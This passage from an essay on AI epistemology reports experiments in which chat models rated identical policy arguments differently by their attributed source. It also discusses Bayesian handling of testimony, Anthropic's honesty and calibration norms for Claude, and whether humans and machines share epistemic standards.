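Loi began with 26 exploratory conversations, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. In each, the model rated the strength of a short policy argument from 0 to 1, then rated the same text when it was attributed to various politicians and institutes. In one conversation, Sonnet 4 gave 0.65 to an unattributed argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt. It gave the argument 0.60 when it was attributed to a Social Democratic leader, and said the argument was out of character for her party. In another, an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to a fiscal conservative, because his apparent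 change of mind made it more credible. After some conversations the model endorsed judging arguments regardless of who makes them, but after another it stressed the importance of the source. Each conversation included several ratings in sequence, so earlier ones could have influenced later ones.

A larger study with a published plan used separate requests to collect 2,976 ratings from five chat models and an automated evaluator. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings of two arguments about AI policy, each attributed to a left-wing antiwar group and a conservative student organization.

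| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

A preference for one group would produce the same gap between the groups for both arguments, and a better argument would be rated higher by the same amount under both names. Even together, these effects could not produce a gap of 0.28 in one row and 0.02 in the opposite direction in the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed interactions between argument and source in some German and Swiss comparisons, while GPT-4o and the evaluator showed only small ones. The models may rate an argument lower when it seems out of character for its source. But the study did not separate this from how credible or knowledgeable the source seemed, and Loi does not claim to have isolated the cause.

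People have a related weakness. Loi cites a 2018 experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial sayings when the researchers attributed them to politicians of their own party.

One response is to tell models to ignore sources. Loi calls this the "Platonic" approach and thinks it suits proofs and other claims that anyone can check. But most of what a model reads is testimony, where it matters who is speaking. An endorsement of a carbon tax is more informative from a conservative institute than from an environmental group, because the institute may suffer for it. Loi therefore prefers a "Liberal" constitution, with public rules that let a model consider sources but require it to treat all sides alike.

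Bayes' rule supports Loi's point about testimony. Suppose an environmental group would endorse the tax 90% of the time if it would work and 80% of the time if it would not, while the conservative institute would endorse it 30% and 5% of the time, respectively. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.5 that the tax would work should move to about 0.53 after the group's endorsement and 0.86 after the institute's. An ideal agent would take the source into account, so Carr's ideal is not "Platonic" in Loi's sense. But the agent should not conclude that the institute's argument is better reasoned than an identical one from the group. Loi faults the models' written explanations for letting a judgment about the source affect a score for the argument's strength.

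### What Anthropic asks of Claude

At least one developer, Anthropic, has put some epistemic norms in writing. *Claude's Constitution*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January, describes how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave and is used in their training. The document treats calibration as part of honesty. It says Claude should match its uncertainty to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and not give vague answers to avoid controversy.

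Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than many people expect one another to be. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift. Anthropic reasons that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people will need to trust what these systems tell them. Because Claude talks with so many people, a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could also damage trust in all the others. Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, because small nudges to millions of people could make a society's opinions more uniform.

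Unlike Ma and Valton's reasons, these depend on Claude's position in society rather than its speed or memory, and a person with a comparable audience would have similar reasons to be careful. The forum post *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* recommends much of the constitution as advice for people, with "you" in place of "Claude". The advice on calibration transfers easily, but the argument based on Claude's millions of simultaneous conversations does not apply to most readers.

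The stricter demands mostly concern what Claude tells people. For forming beliefs, Anthropic asks for calibration and sound reasoning in the section on honesty but gives no updating rule. It also doesn't explain when a source's identity counts as evidence, so Loi's problem remains unsolved. The permission to differ from official bodies needs similar care, because an expert agency's statement is itself evidence, often the best the model has. This lack of detail is partly deliberate, since Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules and reserves rules for cases such as when errors are severe or people could exploit the absence of a rule. Outsiders can still test Claude's calibration without knowing how it forms its beliefs. The document is evidence only of what Anthropic intends, and the company acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not match it.

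### Aim, standard and procedure

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether people and machines have the same aim, whether the same standard of success applies to them, and whether they should follow the same procedure.

Aims vary among people and among machines at least as much as between the two groups. Accurate credences are the aim for both a weather forecaster and a weather program. The driver at the bridge wanted to get into town, and the mail sorter's designer wanted letters in the right bins. Pollock thought that we reason about what to believe only to solve practical problems. Hitchcock objects that the ancient Greek cosmologists wanted to know the shape of the earth out of simple curiosity. Developers choose a machine's aim, or training instills it, perhaps imperfectly.

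When humans and machines have the same aim, a common standard is easy to defend. The Brier score does not depend on who holds the credences. Carr's ranking has accuracy at the top, and Thorstad allows that bounded rationality may begin from a general standard, such as promoting as much accuracy as possible, then applied to each agent's situation. They disagree about whether an agent that has done its best still falls short. Carr would say that it does but has an excuse, while a defender of the strong reading would deny that it falls short at all. An engineer who ranks programs by their expected accuracy on a given machine gets the same order on either view.

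A common procedure is hard to justify by appeal to a common standard. Even Carr gives an agent that has forgotten its evidence a different instruction from one that has not. But her account of convention contains a separate reason for sharing rules. Two agents who draw different conclusions from the same evidence will sometimes regard each other's conclusions as unreliable, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other. People who rely on a program's testimony therefore have some reason to want it to reason as they do.

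This reason is weaker when the program has a track record. Papamarkou and colleagues' controller treats a model's message like a sensor reading. It requires an estimate of how often the message is right, but not an account of how the model produced it. A hospital can judge a diagnostic program the same way if it eventually learns which illnesses its patients had. Nobody can compile such a record for advice on a policy that a country will try only once, so people have to examine the argument, and a program is more useful if it reasons in steps they can check.
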